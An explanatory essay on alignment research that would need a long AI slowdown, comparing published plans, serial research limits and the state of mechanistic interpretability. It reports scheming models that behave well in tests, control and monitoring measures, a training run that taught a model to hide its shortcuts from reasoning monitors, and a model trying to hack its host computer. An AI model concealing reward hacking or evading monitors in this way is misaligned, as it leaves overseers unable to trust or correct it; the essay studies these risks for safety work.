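# Alignment Research That Would Need an AI Slowdown of Years

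## What planners reserve for a long slowdown

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour what its developers or users intend, including when nobody can check. Companies that build large AI models do this today mostly by trial and correction: they train a model, test how it behaves, and train it again where the behaviour is bad. Many researchers doubt that this will be enough for systems much more capable than people, and several of them have published plans for getting through the arrival of such systems. The plans differ most in how much time they count on. Some count on a few months. Others ask governments to slow AI development for ten years or longer, and it is mainly these long plans that have room for the full versions of five research agendas:

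- Mechanistic interpretability: working out from a neural network's internals what it is computing, ideally well enough to rule out hidden goals.
- Agent foundations: a mathematical theory of what goals, beliefs and agency are, and of what happens to them as a mind grows more capable.
- Provably safe designs: AI systems that somebody can prove to meet a specification, meaning a precise statement of what the system must or must not do.
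- New training methods: replacements for the present way of training models, with alignment as a design aim from the start.
- Human intelligence enhancement: making people smarter, either biologically or through whole brain emulation, which means running a model of a particular brain on a computer in enough detail to reproduce its thinking.

The failure that worries planners most is scheming, in which an AI pursues its own goals while deliberately hiding this from its overseers. Testing an AI and correcting its faults works badly against scheming, because a capable schemer will behave well in the tests. The worry grows with capability, and planners usually distinguish two levels. Human-expert-level AI matches or beats top human experts at nearly all intellectual work but is not vastly beyond them. Superintelligence is far beyond the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Between these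 levels, most planners expect a handoff, the point at which humans let AI systems manage further AI development, including its safety. How well anyone can prepare for a handoff depends on lead time, which is the time a developer or coalition can spend on safety before a less careful rival catches up. Governments or companies can create more lead time through a slowdown, a deliberate reduction in the pace of frontier AI development. A pause is a slowdown in which general capabilities stop rising.

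### Five plans, sorted by will and time

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026, gives the most detailed account of what a decade-long slowdown would be for. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group around Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Its six authors present the plan as a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and superintelligence arrives in 2040, about ten years later than they would otherwise expect. They recommend this course but do not predict it. They put the chance of something like it at 5 to 20%, according to Luisa Rodriguez's podcast interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026).

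The paper recommends Plan A and compares it with four others, B, C, D and S, which correspond to the main ways the US might respond to the problem or fail to. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the paper's six authors and chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, had used most of these letters in an October 2025 essay, *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. The time given for Plan B below comes from that essay.

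| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Governments, to the point of a full shutdown | Open-ended | Frontier development stops |
| A | The US and China together | About a decade | Capabilities rise under a shared ceiling, then pause at human-expert level |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Washington protects the American lead, possibly by sabotaging rivals |
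| C | The leading company | 1 to 12 months | The company spends its lead on safety, then hands off |
| D | A few employees of the leading company | Almost none | The company races on and the employees add what safety measures they can |

The rows are ordered by political will, and more political will mostly means more time. The exception is at the top of the table, where the AI Futures Project chose the shorter option over the longer one. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* explains that the team thinks an agreement to freeze AI altogether would be unstable, because a deal would survive only if countries kept making progress and the public saw some benefit.

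### What a company does with months

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, another of the six, describe the technical side of Plan C in an alignment roadmap, one of the supplements to *AI 2040*. They call it a very rough draft and ask readers to treat it as internal research notes, so its details may well change.

The company in Plan C has a lead of 1 to 12 months, and its management is willing to make real sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, to lower the risk of an AI takeover. By default, it keeps scaling until its models could run AI development and safety research by themselves if they were trustworthy, then pauses. The argument for pausing at this level is that stronger models get through more safety work per month and are also more useful to study, because they are closer to the systems that pose the danger. The company uses most of its lead during this pause, keeps some so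 that the AIs do not have to rush afterwards, and then hands development and safety research over to them.

During the pause, the company relies on three forms of testing and iteration. Control evaluations check whether monitoring and restrictions would stop a model that was trying to do harm. These are the easiest to get right, because they require estimating only what the model can do, not what it wants. Misalignment analogies are models that researchers have caught misbehaving, or have made to misbehave, in ways that resemble scheming. Researchers test remedies on them and hope that these also work on real schemers. Behavioural tests then measure whether a model is fit for handoff: whether it does good work on questions that are hard to check, such as safety research and philosophy, and whether it follows instructions and lets humans correct it. Behavioural tests mean little unless the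 company has already dealt with scheming, so the company depends mostly on the analogies.

Greenblatt and Larsen write that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C, and that a company would follow the plan only because it had no better option in so little time.

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation group Apollo Research, made a similar selection in *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025). Hobbhahn assumed that AI able to replace a top AI researcher might exist by 2027 and asked what a company should have ready. The first layer of the plan is monitoring, control, security, and keeping models' written reasoning legible to humans. The second layer includes longer-range interpretability work, to be continued if there is capacity.

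Joshua Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, from the same month, describes three outcomes that an imaginary responsible developer could aim for. The developer could make human safety researchers obsolete by handing their work to trustworthy AIs, help bring about a "long coordinated pause", or give up its place at the frontier. The pause depends on other developers and governments joining in.

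A national law could also slow development by requiring every developer to wait two or three months before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. No company would lose ground to its domestic rivals by waiting, and the waits would add up over several generations of models. But each wait would be long enough only to examine a finished model and perhaps repair it, so nobody would start designing a different kind of AI during one.

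### What governments would do with a decade

Larsen told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that Plan A would spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Under the plan, after the deal, both countries put their AI chips into declared data centres that the other side can audit, and companies publish their research. From the early 2030s the two governments together raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, and in the mid-2030s they hold it at human-expert level.

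The alignment work goes through four stages, which Kokotajlo set out in the interview:

1. Developers build strong control systems, in which independently trained AIs monitor one another and adversarial teams keep attacking the defences.
2. Researchers use interpretability, better data and redesigned training to produce human-expert-level AIs that are honest and cooperative, although nobody can yet guarantee this for every situation.
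3. Developers deploy vast numbers of these AIs on alignment research, possibly thinking much faster than humans.
4. This workforce develops systems that are more robustly understandable, or provably safe.

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text of *AI 2040*, describes the first stage in more detail. The data centres would have so little outgoing bandwidth that a model would need decades to copy itself out. Guards would search visitors for USB drives, and AIs from other companies and countries would watch every action and report anything suspicious to humans. These measures would not contain a superintelligence, so the plan stops at human-expert level. While the AIs are boxed in, the first research task is to get them to do whatever work is needed to make them or their successors trustworthy enough for the third stage. In Alexander's best case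 for the fourth stage, a more mathematical kind of AI replaces today's machine-learning systems, and researchers prove that it is aligned or at least willing to accept correction.

Plan A also ends in a handoff, but it sets a higher standard of evidence. In Plan C, a company whose lead is running out hands off to models that have passed the best tests it could build in the time. In Plan A, humans hand off when they are very certain that the AIs are aligned, which the scenario puts at around 2040. Even then the AIs need not hurry, and if they report that a safe superintelligence will take until 2100, Alexander would let them take that long.

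A pause in the mid-2030s and a handoff in 2040 would leave about five years for alignment research by genius-level AIs, not the ten or so that Alexander speaks of. The years between the deal and the pause are also useful, though researchers would have weaker AI assistants then.

### Stopping before or after AI can do the research

Plan A's pause comes once AI systems can do most research. The other kind of slowdown comes before that point. Its most developed version is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-standing alignment non-profit in Berkeley. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes that a coalition led by the US and China halt dangerous advances in capabilities while leaving current, safe applications in use. The coalition would cap the computation used in training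 runs and verify the cap by tracking AI chips. The halt would have no fixed end date and would last until AI development could proceed without the risk of catastrophe. Plan S is a slowdown of the same kind.

Under an early halt, human researchers do the work, with AI tools no better than those that existed when the halt began. They don't have to rely on AI researchers that might be scheming. But they work at human speed, and Kokotajlo thinks a decade would probably be too short for humans alone. They also cannot test their methods on human-expert-level AI, because none exists. That is a serious handicap for an experimental field such as interpretability, and a smaller one for agent foundations, where much of the work is mathematics. Human enhancement fits an early halt best, because smarter researchers would make it possible to end the halt. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, has argued for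 using a halt in this way.

A late pause, by contrast, offers an enormous amount of AI labour and the right models to study, but nobody can use either with confidence until the first two stages have worked. The five agendas therefore benefit unequally from Plan A's many AI researchers. Interpretability and new training methods belong to the second stage, so humans and weaker or closely guarded AIs would have to produce a good enough first version of each before anyone could trust the stronger AIs to do alignment research. Provably safe design comes in the fourth stage, so it gets the full benefit.

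### Which agendas need the long version

Planners reserve human enhancement for long slowdowns more clearly than any other agenda. Greenblatt and Larsen list whole brain emulation among the alternatives to handing off, in case aligning AI turns out to be very hard. They guess, with very low confidence, that it would take several years even with massive AI labour, and judge it very hard under Plan B and almost hopeless under Plan C. They consider biological enhancement of adults even more speculative.

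Provably safe design is the last of Plan A's four stages, after years of work by trusted AIs, and it is not among Plan C's three core methods. A company with a few months would have to leave any such redesign to the AIs it hands off to.

It is harder to tell whether agent foundations belongs in a long slowdown, because the plans hardly mention it. It appears in none of Plan A's four stages, although anyone who wants to prove that a system is aligned will need a precise account of alignment. The view that it needs a long slowdown comes mainly from MIRI, where much of the agenda began. In early 2024, MIRI announced that it was putting policy first, because it thought alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time unless governments slowed AI down.

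The short plans include interpretability and new training methods, but only in limited forms. Hobbhahn's first layer includes monitoring some of a model's internal signals, which can be useful long before anyone understands the model as a whole. Greenblatt and Larsen would welcome a tool for decoding reasoning that a model does not put into words, if tests showed that it worked, as one of several aids in detecting schemers. They would also change training where there is good reason to expect less scheming as a result, for instance by altering what a model knows about its own situation while it learns. These measures adjust systems that the company already has. In Plan A, Kokotajlo expects that developers may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and restart training with a different architecture. A company with a three-month lead does not have time for even one such restart.

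### How long a deal could last

A research agenda that needs fifteen years is of little use in a slowdown that lasts eight. Alexander argues that the parties to Plan A should aim to get what they want from it within a decade or two, for several reasons. One is the record of arms control agreements. The START treaties between Washington and Moscow held for a few decades before Russia suspended the last of them in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Another reason is that countries could cheat. The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find about 98.5% of existing AI chips and calculates that a country training a secret AI on the remaining 1.5% would need somewhat more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. A third is that chips and algorithms improve every year. Once a university-sized computer can train a dangerous AI, inspectors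 will have no realistic way to find every computer that size. Alexander adds that a long delay leaves the world exposed to dangers that advanced AI might help with, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

A reader of Zvi's post objected that the pause could not hold because, with millions of expert-level AIs at work, superintelligence would follow within a few years regardless of the rules. A member of the team replied that legal computing power would be closely monitored and that a secret project would have at most about a thirtieth of the computing power the leading companies had before the deal. The team's best guess was that such a project had around a 10% chance of reaching human-expert-level AI undetected before 2040, and that the deal itself had more like a 50% chance of dissolving or seriously degrading by then.

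A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog thought the first figure was too low, because the deal would slow America down, so China would gain from signing it and cheating even if its secret project failed. This is a good reason to expect attempts, but a weaker reason to think one would succeed with so little computing power. In any case, the second figure matters more for research that takes years, because by these figures political breakdown is five times as likely as a successful secret project.

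Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, but the team estimates a roughly 50% chance that the deal will be broken or badly weakened by 2040. If that risk is spread evenly over the eleven years from 2029, it comes to about 6% a year. At this rate, a deal has a 73% chance of lasting five years and a 28% chance of lasting twenty. Some work cannot begin until human-expert-level AI exists, in about 2035, and there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the deal will have failed by then. The even spread is a simplification, and a deal that survived its first crises might well become more stable.

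A breakdown of the deal would leave the research unfinished and could also make the race faster. Computing power keeps growing during a slowdown, and Kokotajlo warns that countries returning to the race could have ten or even a hundred times as much as when they stopped, so everything would then go faster than if there had been no deal. To prevent this, the team wants each side to be able to destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal began.

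Zvi, who takes Plan A seriously without endorsing it, accepts a criticism that applies to long slowdowns generally, that alignment has to be hard enough to need one but easy enough to solve before the deal collapses. By the planners' figures, the research would have to take longer than the 1 to 12 months of Plan C but less than the decade or two that Alexander allows.

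## Why some alignment research takes years

In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo imagines a billion AI researchers thinking a hundred times faster than people. Each could do a century of thinking in a year, so nobody would need to slow AI down for a decade if alignment research consisted only of thinking.

When researchers think faster, much of their work speeds up by less. The length of a training run depends on the available chips, and experiments on large models compete for the same chips. A child with enhanced intelligence would still need about twenty years to become a researcher. Some faults show up only after a system has been running for a long time, or once it is too powerful to correct. Even purely theoretical work has to proceed in order, because later ideas build on earlier ones.

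### Adding up the steps

Suppose a research programme is a chain of serial steps, meaning that no step can begin until the one before it has finished. Write tᵢ for the time human researchers would need for step i, and sᵢ for how many times faster the step goes with AI labour, which is research work done by AI systems. The whole programme then takes

T′ = Σ (tᵢ / sᵢ) = t₁/s₁ + t₂/s₂ + t₃/s₃ + …

A step that nobody can hurry has s = 1. Here is an invented programme that would take human researchers ten years:

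| Kind of step | Years with humans alone | Speed-up | Years with AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 4 | 30 | 0.13 |
| Experiments | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Steps that nobody can hurry | 3 | 1 | 3.00 |
| Total | 10 | | 4.13 |

Although thinking goes thirty times faster, the whole programme goes only 2.4 times faster and still takes about 4.1 years. Infinitely fast thinking would save another seven weeks, bringing the total down to 4 years, while doubling the speed of the experiments would save six months. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law: the part of a job you can't speed up limits what you gain by speeding up the rest.

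The sum assumes that every step has to wait for the one before it. If the three years that can't be shortened could start on the first day, alongside the thinking and the experiments, the programme would take three years instead of 4.1. This is possible for a study that follows people as they grow up, but a trial of a finished AI system has to come last.

The formula also treats the list of steps as fixed, although better researchers would skip some of them. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that automating AI research could improve "research taste" as well as add researchers, because AI systems could develop it much more quickly than people can. A researcher with better taste runs fewer experiments that lead nowhere. But running these AI systems takes computing power, and a company that gives them half of its supply has less left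 for testing their ideas.

### Serial and parallel research

In 2022, Nate Soares of MIRI used a toy model to distinguish serial from parallel alignment research. Suppose that aligning a very capable AI requires 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into parallel pieces that each take one person five years, so 180 people could finish them all in five years. The other 100 consist of four serial pieces, each of which takes 25 years however many people work on it. The research therefore takes at least 25 years. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of the parallel work.

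Soares was arguing against researchers who justify advancing AI capabilities by saying that their work advances alignment even more. In this model, they are using up scarce calendar time to do the kind of work that a larger workforce could do later.

As a rule of thumb, Soares treats work as parallel when it mostly involves observing how models behave, since many people can do that at once. He treats it as serial when it depends on finding the right concepts, as a theory of minds and goals would. Much current research falls between the two. In interpretability, for example, somebody had to find a workable method for analyzing the parts of a transformer (the kind of network behind today's language models) before hundreds of people could apply it.

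Soares points to how mathematics and physics have developed to explain why one piece of theory might take 25 years. A field often builds its tools around concepts that are slightly wrong. The next generation learns the tools young, sees the problem from a new angle and replaces the concepts. Soares sees this pattern in the history of analysis and quantum physics, and thinks that if alignment needs three such rounds, five years won't be enough no matter how many people work on it. Some advances also seem to need one person working alone for years, as with Einstein's general relativity.

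Soares also tried several ways of getting more than one capable research leader to pursue the same research direction, to save calendar time, but none worked. People who can make progress on alignment at all tend to follow their own intuitions, which lead them in different directions.

It isn't clear how much of this applies to AI labour. If the 25 years are all thinking, AIs that think thirty times faster would finish in ten months, and the part of the work that Soares considers the bottleneck would shrink the most. Copies of one model also share their intuitions, so they might work together on a single approach more easily than Soares's colleagues did. But Soares's 25 years include the wait for a new generation with a fresh view. A developer can train a new model in months, but it may lack the fresh view that makes a new generation useful, because it will have learned the old concepts from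 much the same literature.

Critics of the toy model point out that its historical examples all come from mathematics and theoretical science, which are among the most serial activities. Engineering is much easier to divide among many people, and wartime governments have sped it up enormously by paying for more workers. Defenders answer that alignment is not yet engineering, because nobody can say, even in principle, what doing it would involve. Once somebody can, a very large workforce could usefully work on the details.

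A different criticism seems stronger to me than either side of that exchange allows.

Researchers may not need a complete theory of alignment before dangerous systems arrive. Practical methods that work for current models could be enough, if those models then help researchers extend the methods to the next models before anybody builds them. This would replace the 25-year chain with many short ones. The methods would have to stay ahead of capabilities at every stage, which a slowdown would make easier.

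Capabilities research has serial steps too. Epoch AI sketches three courses that technology could take after AI systems automate research. Without binding limits on parallel work, growth explodes. Soft limits slow the explosion, and hard limits prevent it. Either kind of limit would give alignment researchers some extra time without a treaty. How much that helped them would depend on which field had the longer chain of serial steps. There is some reason to think it is alignment, because developers have made models more capable largely by scaling them up and trying things out, with little theory.

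### Why three months would be too few

Kokotajlo expects alignment to take more than a few months, and probably more than a year, even with expert-level AIs helping. One reason given in the interview is that a scheming AI behaves well in tests, so developers lack fast and reliable feedback on the faults that matter most.

Another reason is that today's AI is far from superintelligence. Kokotajlo expects perhaps several paradigm changes along the way, with several training runs in each paradigm and many adjustments to how the training works. A method that made one kind of system safe may not work on the next. If developers had to stop and restart five times, and each restart took four months, the restarts alone would take twenty months.

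Some safety measures also slow development each time developers use them. If a safer training method needs 30% more computation, a six-month run on the same chips takes nearly eight months. Kokotajlo thinks it is probably impossible to build an aligned superintelligence at the maximum possible speed, just as nobody can build a safe car while spending nothing on safety.

The last argument appeals to history. Making a mind that is smarter than its makers and shares their values is a deep unsolved problem, and, as Kokotajlo says, "Most things take more than three months." That is true, but people did those things at human speed. Three months at a hundred times that speed is 25 years of thought, and people have solved many hard problems in 25 years.

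Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine is a real example of a project that fast thinking could shorten only in part. The company settled the design within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, drawing on years of earlier research. American regulators did not authorise the vaccine until that December, because the company first had to make it, give it to thousands of volunteers and wait to see who fell ill. In the invented programme above, three months would be enough for all four years of thinking but only about four months' worth of the experiments, leaving most of the experiments and all of the waiting still to do.

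So the appeal to history depends on the assumption that alignment involves a lot of testing and waiting. It also gives no basis for choosing between two years and ten. Kokotajlo thinks a billion trustworthy AIs could plausibly finish the job in a few years, which at their speed would be several centuries of thought. If they needed that long, either the problem is extraordinarily deep or slower steps, such as testing, would take up most of those years.

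### A failure that looked like an improvement

The argument about hidden faults is the strongest of these, and Google has published a small example of such a fault. Models in training sometimes find shortcuts, ways of earning a high score without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

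Over the run, talk of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%. Anybody who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the training was working, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% is a fair measure of how much more often the model took shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the training did not apply to the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly level, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

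Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had already warned of this danger in March 2025. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, they showed that a second model that reads the reasoning can catch cheating far better than one that sees only actions and outputs, but cautioned that penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can teach it to cheat without saying so. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cited the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

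Google's case was mild because the shortcuts left traces in the solutions and Google had a second run to compare with. A scheming model waiting for a better opportunity would leave no such traces.

Simple errors can also last a long time. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's written reasoning to the scoring used in training. The same error affected the earlier models Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 before anyone noticed. Anthropic had already found a smaller error of the same kind in Opus 4.6, and Redwood argues the company should have reworked its process then.

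Sometimes a problem stays hidden because nobody has built a test for it. Cheng (2026) notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which makes that reasoning less trustworthy as evidence. Nobody knew about this ability when the model came out because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet.

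A problem found late takes longer to fix than one found early. Researchers may have to retrain the affected models and repeat studies that relied on them. If an affected model helped train or check its successors, they have to examine those too. A slowdown gives them time to do this before the next generation of models arrives. But they would still need a test that a scheming model can't pass, and ten years of running tests that it can pass would be worth little more than one year.

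### Whether research can advance without stronger models

The opposing argument is that alignment research advances mainly by studying stronger models, so extra time without them would help little. Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher, argued this in *AI pause will likely backfire*, a 2023 essay written when GPT-4 was the strongest public model. According to Belrose, people rarely get a complex system right on the first try, so developers have to observe what it does, correct it and look again. A pause would limit them to models that Belrose thought they could already align pretty well.

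Belrose treats the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as a natural experiment, because alignment researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to study. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments. Belrose thinks little of this work proved useful and some of it was misleading. The methods that turned language models into helpful assistants, such as training on human ratings of their answers, arrived along with the models and also made them more capable. Belrose concludes that alignment and capabilities are almost inseparable, and that a pause would bring a "winter" in which researchers settle on plausible but false ideas because no experiment can refute them.

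In the formula, a pause adds a wait before every experiment that needs a stronger model, which is a real drawback of the kind of early halt MIRI wants. But the evidence from before 2020 is weaker than it looks. The field was tiny, and if the problem is as hard as MIRI believes, we would expect a few people to fail at it for a few years. The later successes are also disputable, since a model that has learned to behave well may not have acquired the goals its developers wanted.

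The objection mostly doesn't apply to a late pause, because researchers would have human-expert-level AIs to study. Greenblatt has argued that in a fast enough takeoff, not pausing would break the feedback loop. If AI went from expert level to far beyond it in less than a year, people would have only a few months with the models that matter before they had to rely on them. Greenblatt roughly estimates that they might spend 7% of their effort on safety in those months. A two-year pause could raise that to 70% and give them about ten times as much calendar time. Greenblatt guesses that this would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a third or a half, but recommends it only if progress looks likely to be that fast.

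Belrose expects slow progress by default, with each model only modestly stronger than the last. Like Kokotajlo, Belrose worries about the computing power that would build up during a pause. If chips' performance for a given price doubles every two and a half years, it grows 16-fold in a ten-year pause and 256-fold in twenty years. The first models trained afterwards might be so different that the lessons of the pause no longer applied. Raising the limit on capabilities gradually, as Plan A does, would make the change less abrupt, though Belrose doubts that governments would end a pause so carefully.

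Belrose also disputes that hidden faults are likely. Developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which they can't do with a brain. The standard training method, gradient descent, adjusts all those numbers in whatever direction improves the score. Belrose argues that this makes gradient descent almost impossible to trick, because secret plans don't improve the score and so training will tend to remove them.

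Google's accident shows a weakness in this argument. Taking shortcuts raised the model's score and mentioning them lowered it, so training made the model take more shortcuts and mention them less. Gradient descent worked as Belrose describes, but the score rewarded concealment. Belrose's argument holds only if developers never reward concealment, and Google's developers did so without meaning to.

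How much people would give up for extra research time also depends on how large they think the danger is. Belrose has put the risk of catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment at 1 to 2%, and the chance that a successfully enforced global pause would lead to tyranny at 30 to 40%. With those numbers, a pause would not be worth the risk even if the research went well. Greenblatt has put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 30%.

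The objection about stronger models has also lost some force since 2023. If development halted today, researchers would have models far more capable than GPT-4, and nobody can yet fully explain how even much older models work. For interpretability, at least, a shortage of new models would not become the main obstacle for some years.

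## Mechanistic interpretability mature enough to rule out hidden goals

A scheming model can pass behavioural tests, so developers need evidence from inside the model, which mechanistic interpretability might supply. Researchers can already explain fragments of what large models compute, but ruling out a hidden goal would require explaining nearly the whole model.

### From numbers to concepts

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between positions in the text, and a block of artificial neurons called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each position. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The model's weights are the numbers fixed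 by training, and its activations are the numbers it computes as it processes a particular text.

A model's activations are easy to read but hard to interpret, because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents many more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons and using each neuron for several concepts. A thousand neurons can represent only a thousand concepts if each concept has its own neuron, but they form almost half a million pairs. Alexander's *The Story So Far* (2026), a layman's guide to the field, gives the example of one pair of neurons that means "cat" and an overlapping pair that means "chair". This encoding works as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

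Researchers try to undo this mixing with a sparse autoencoder, a second network. They train it to turn the activations at one point in the model into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then to rebuild the original activations from that list. Each entry in the list is a feature. If the training works, a feature is active only when a particular concept is present, and researchers name it by looking at the texts that activate it most.

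Sparse autoencoders show which concepts are present at a given point in the model, but not how one concept leads to another. Each of their features typically combines a huge number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear response, so the connections between features are very hard to follow. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* proposes to get around this with a transcoder, which is trained to produce the same output as the MLP from the same input, but through a wide layer of features, few of which are active at a time.

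Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Write x(l) for the activations that enter layer l and y(l) for the output of its MLP. The transcoder computes its features a(l) and its imitation ŷ(l) of the MLP's output as

a(l) = JumpReLU(W(l) x(l))

ŷ(l) = D(1, l) a(1) + D(2, l) a(2) + … + D(l, l) a(l)

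JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and D to minimize the squared error ‖ŷ(l) − y(l)‖², summed over all layers, plus a penalty for active features. A heavier penalty gives fewer active features, which are easier to understand, but a less accurate copy of the model.

### Tracing one circuit

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". A person would answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence.

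The researchers first ran the prompt and recorded the active features, of which there are usually around a hundred per token. They then rewrote the model's computation in terms of these features. Because the transcoder is an imperfect copy, they added "error nodes", which stand for whatever the features fail to account for. They also held the attention patterns fixed. With these changes, the input to any feature t is a simple sum, to which each earlier feature s adds

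(activity of s) × (weight of the connection from s to t)

The map of all these contributions is called an attribution graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes those that matter least to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explanation. The researchers then read the remaining graph and group similar features by hand.

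In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates features that make the model more likely to name a capital city. Both groups activate features that promote the word "Austin". A direct path also links Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step route through Texas.

These findings describe the copy, and the original might work differently, so the researchers intervened in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento" even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas. This showed that the answer depended on the intermediate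 step of identifying the state.

### What "mature" would mean

The Dallas circuit explains one answer to one question. An interpretability method would be mature enough to rule out hidden goals only if it met three conditions:

- Coverage: the explanation accounts for nearly all of the computation, on rare inputs as well as common ones.
- Faithfulness: the explanation describes the mechanism that the model really uses, so researchers can predict from it what will happen when they alter the model.
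- Sensitivity: the explanation would reveal a concealed goal if there were one, and researchers know how often it would fail to.

None of this has to be a formal proof. But sensitivity does require some idea of what a goal looks like inside a network, which agent foundations research is meant to supply.

It takes much less to show that a model has a hidden goal than to show that it has none. Suppose developers think there is a 30% chance that a new model has one. They examine it with a method that would find such a goal with probability d and never raises a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden goal falls to

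0.3 (1 − d) / (0.3 (1 − d) + 0.7)

| Chance that the method would find a hidden goal (d) | Chance that there is one after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 99% | 0.4% |

To get below one in a thousand, the developers would need a method that finds about 99.8% of hidden goals. Lindsey and colleagues accept that their method falls far short of this. They expect it could easily miss dangerous computation, so finding nothing would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

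Identifying millions of features doesn't by itself make d high. A hidden goal may lie in the part of the computation that no feature covers, or be active only in situations nobody has tried. It may also have no particular location. In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël suggests that deception could be so diffuse that no single part of a model is deceptive, in which case a complete list of the parts would not contain it.

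Feature labels can also mislead. Alexander writes that a feature researchers took to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or even to text with no logical connection to religion. When Anthropic studied why Claude Mythos Preview sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on, it found active features for security risks and unsafe code. Blocking these features made the model more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to recognise that it should hold back.

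### How much current methods leave unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the Dallas example. Even in those cases, they found only a small part of the mechanism.

Ameisen and colleagues measured the gap more systematically, mostly on an 18-layer research model. When they replaced all its MLPs with a transcoder of 10 million features, the most likely next token stayed the same for 50% of prompts in a set chosen to exclude easy predictions. On a representative prompt, about 61% of the influence from input to output passed only through features, and the rest passed through at least one error node. A more lenient score, which gives credit for partly explained paths, was 80%.

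They also tested faithfulness by making the same change in the copy and in the original and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean they pointed in exactly the same direction), but the differences grew from layer to layer. A long chain of reasoning inside the model is therefore harder to trace reliably than a short one.

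Some of the cases in these averages were complete failures. When Claude refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and nobody could trace where the refusal came from. This matters for safety because a model is most likely to do something its developers have never seen when it gets strange inputs.

Fixed attention patterns cause a different kind of failure, because the graph doesn't explain how those patterns form. Claude answers a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended by picking option B, 1945. The graph shows that it picks B because features mark B as correct, but not how it recognised 1945 as the right year, since that happens in the attention. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended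 the graphs to explain attention patterns by the features that interact to produce them. Features that are inactive because something has suppressed them remain a problem, since a normal graph leaves them out. For example, Claude has features for being unable to answer a question, which are on by default and which familiar names switch off. Explaining why it invents an answer may depend on these missing features.

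The main new tool of 2026, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), explains a model's activations in English. It starts as two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the other reconstructs the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. The trained systems recover 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. Always guessing the average activation would recover 0%.

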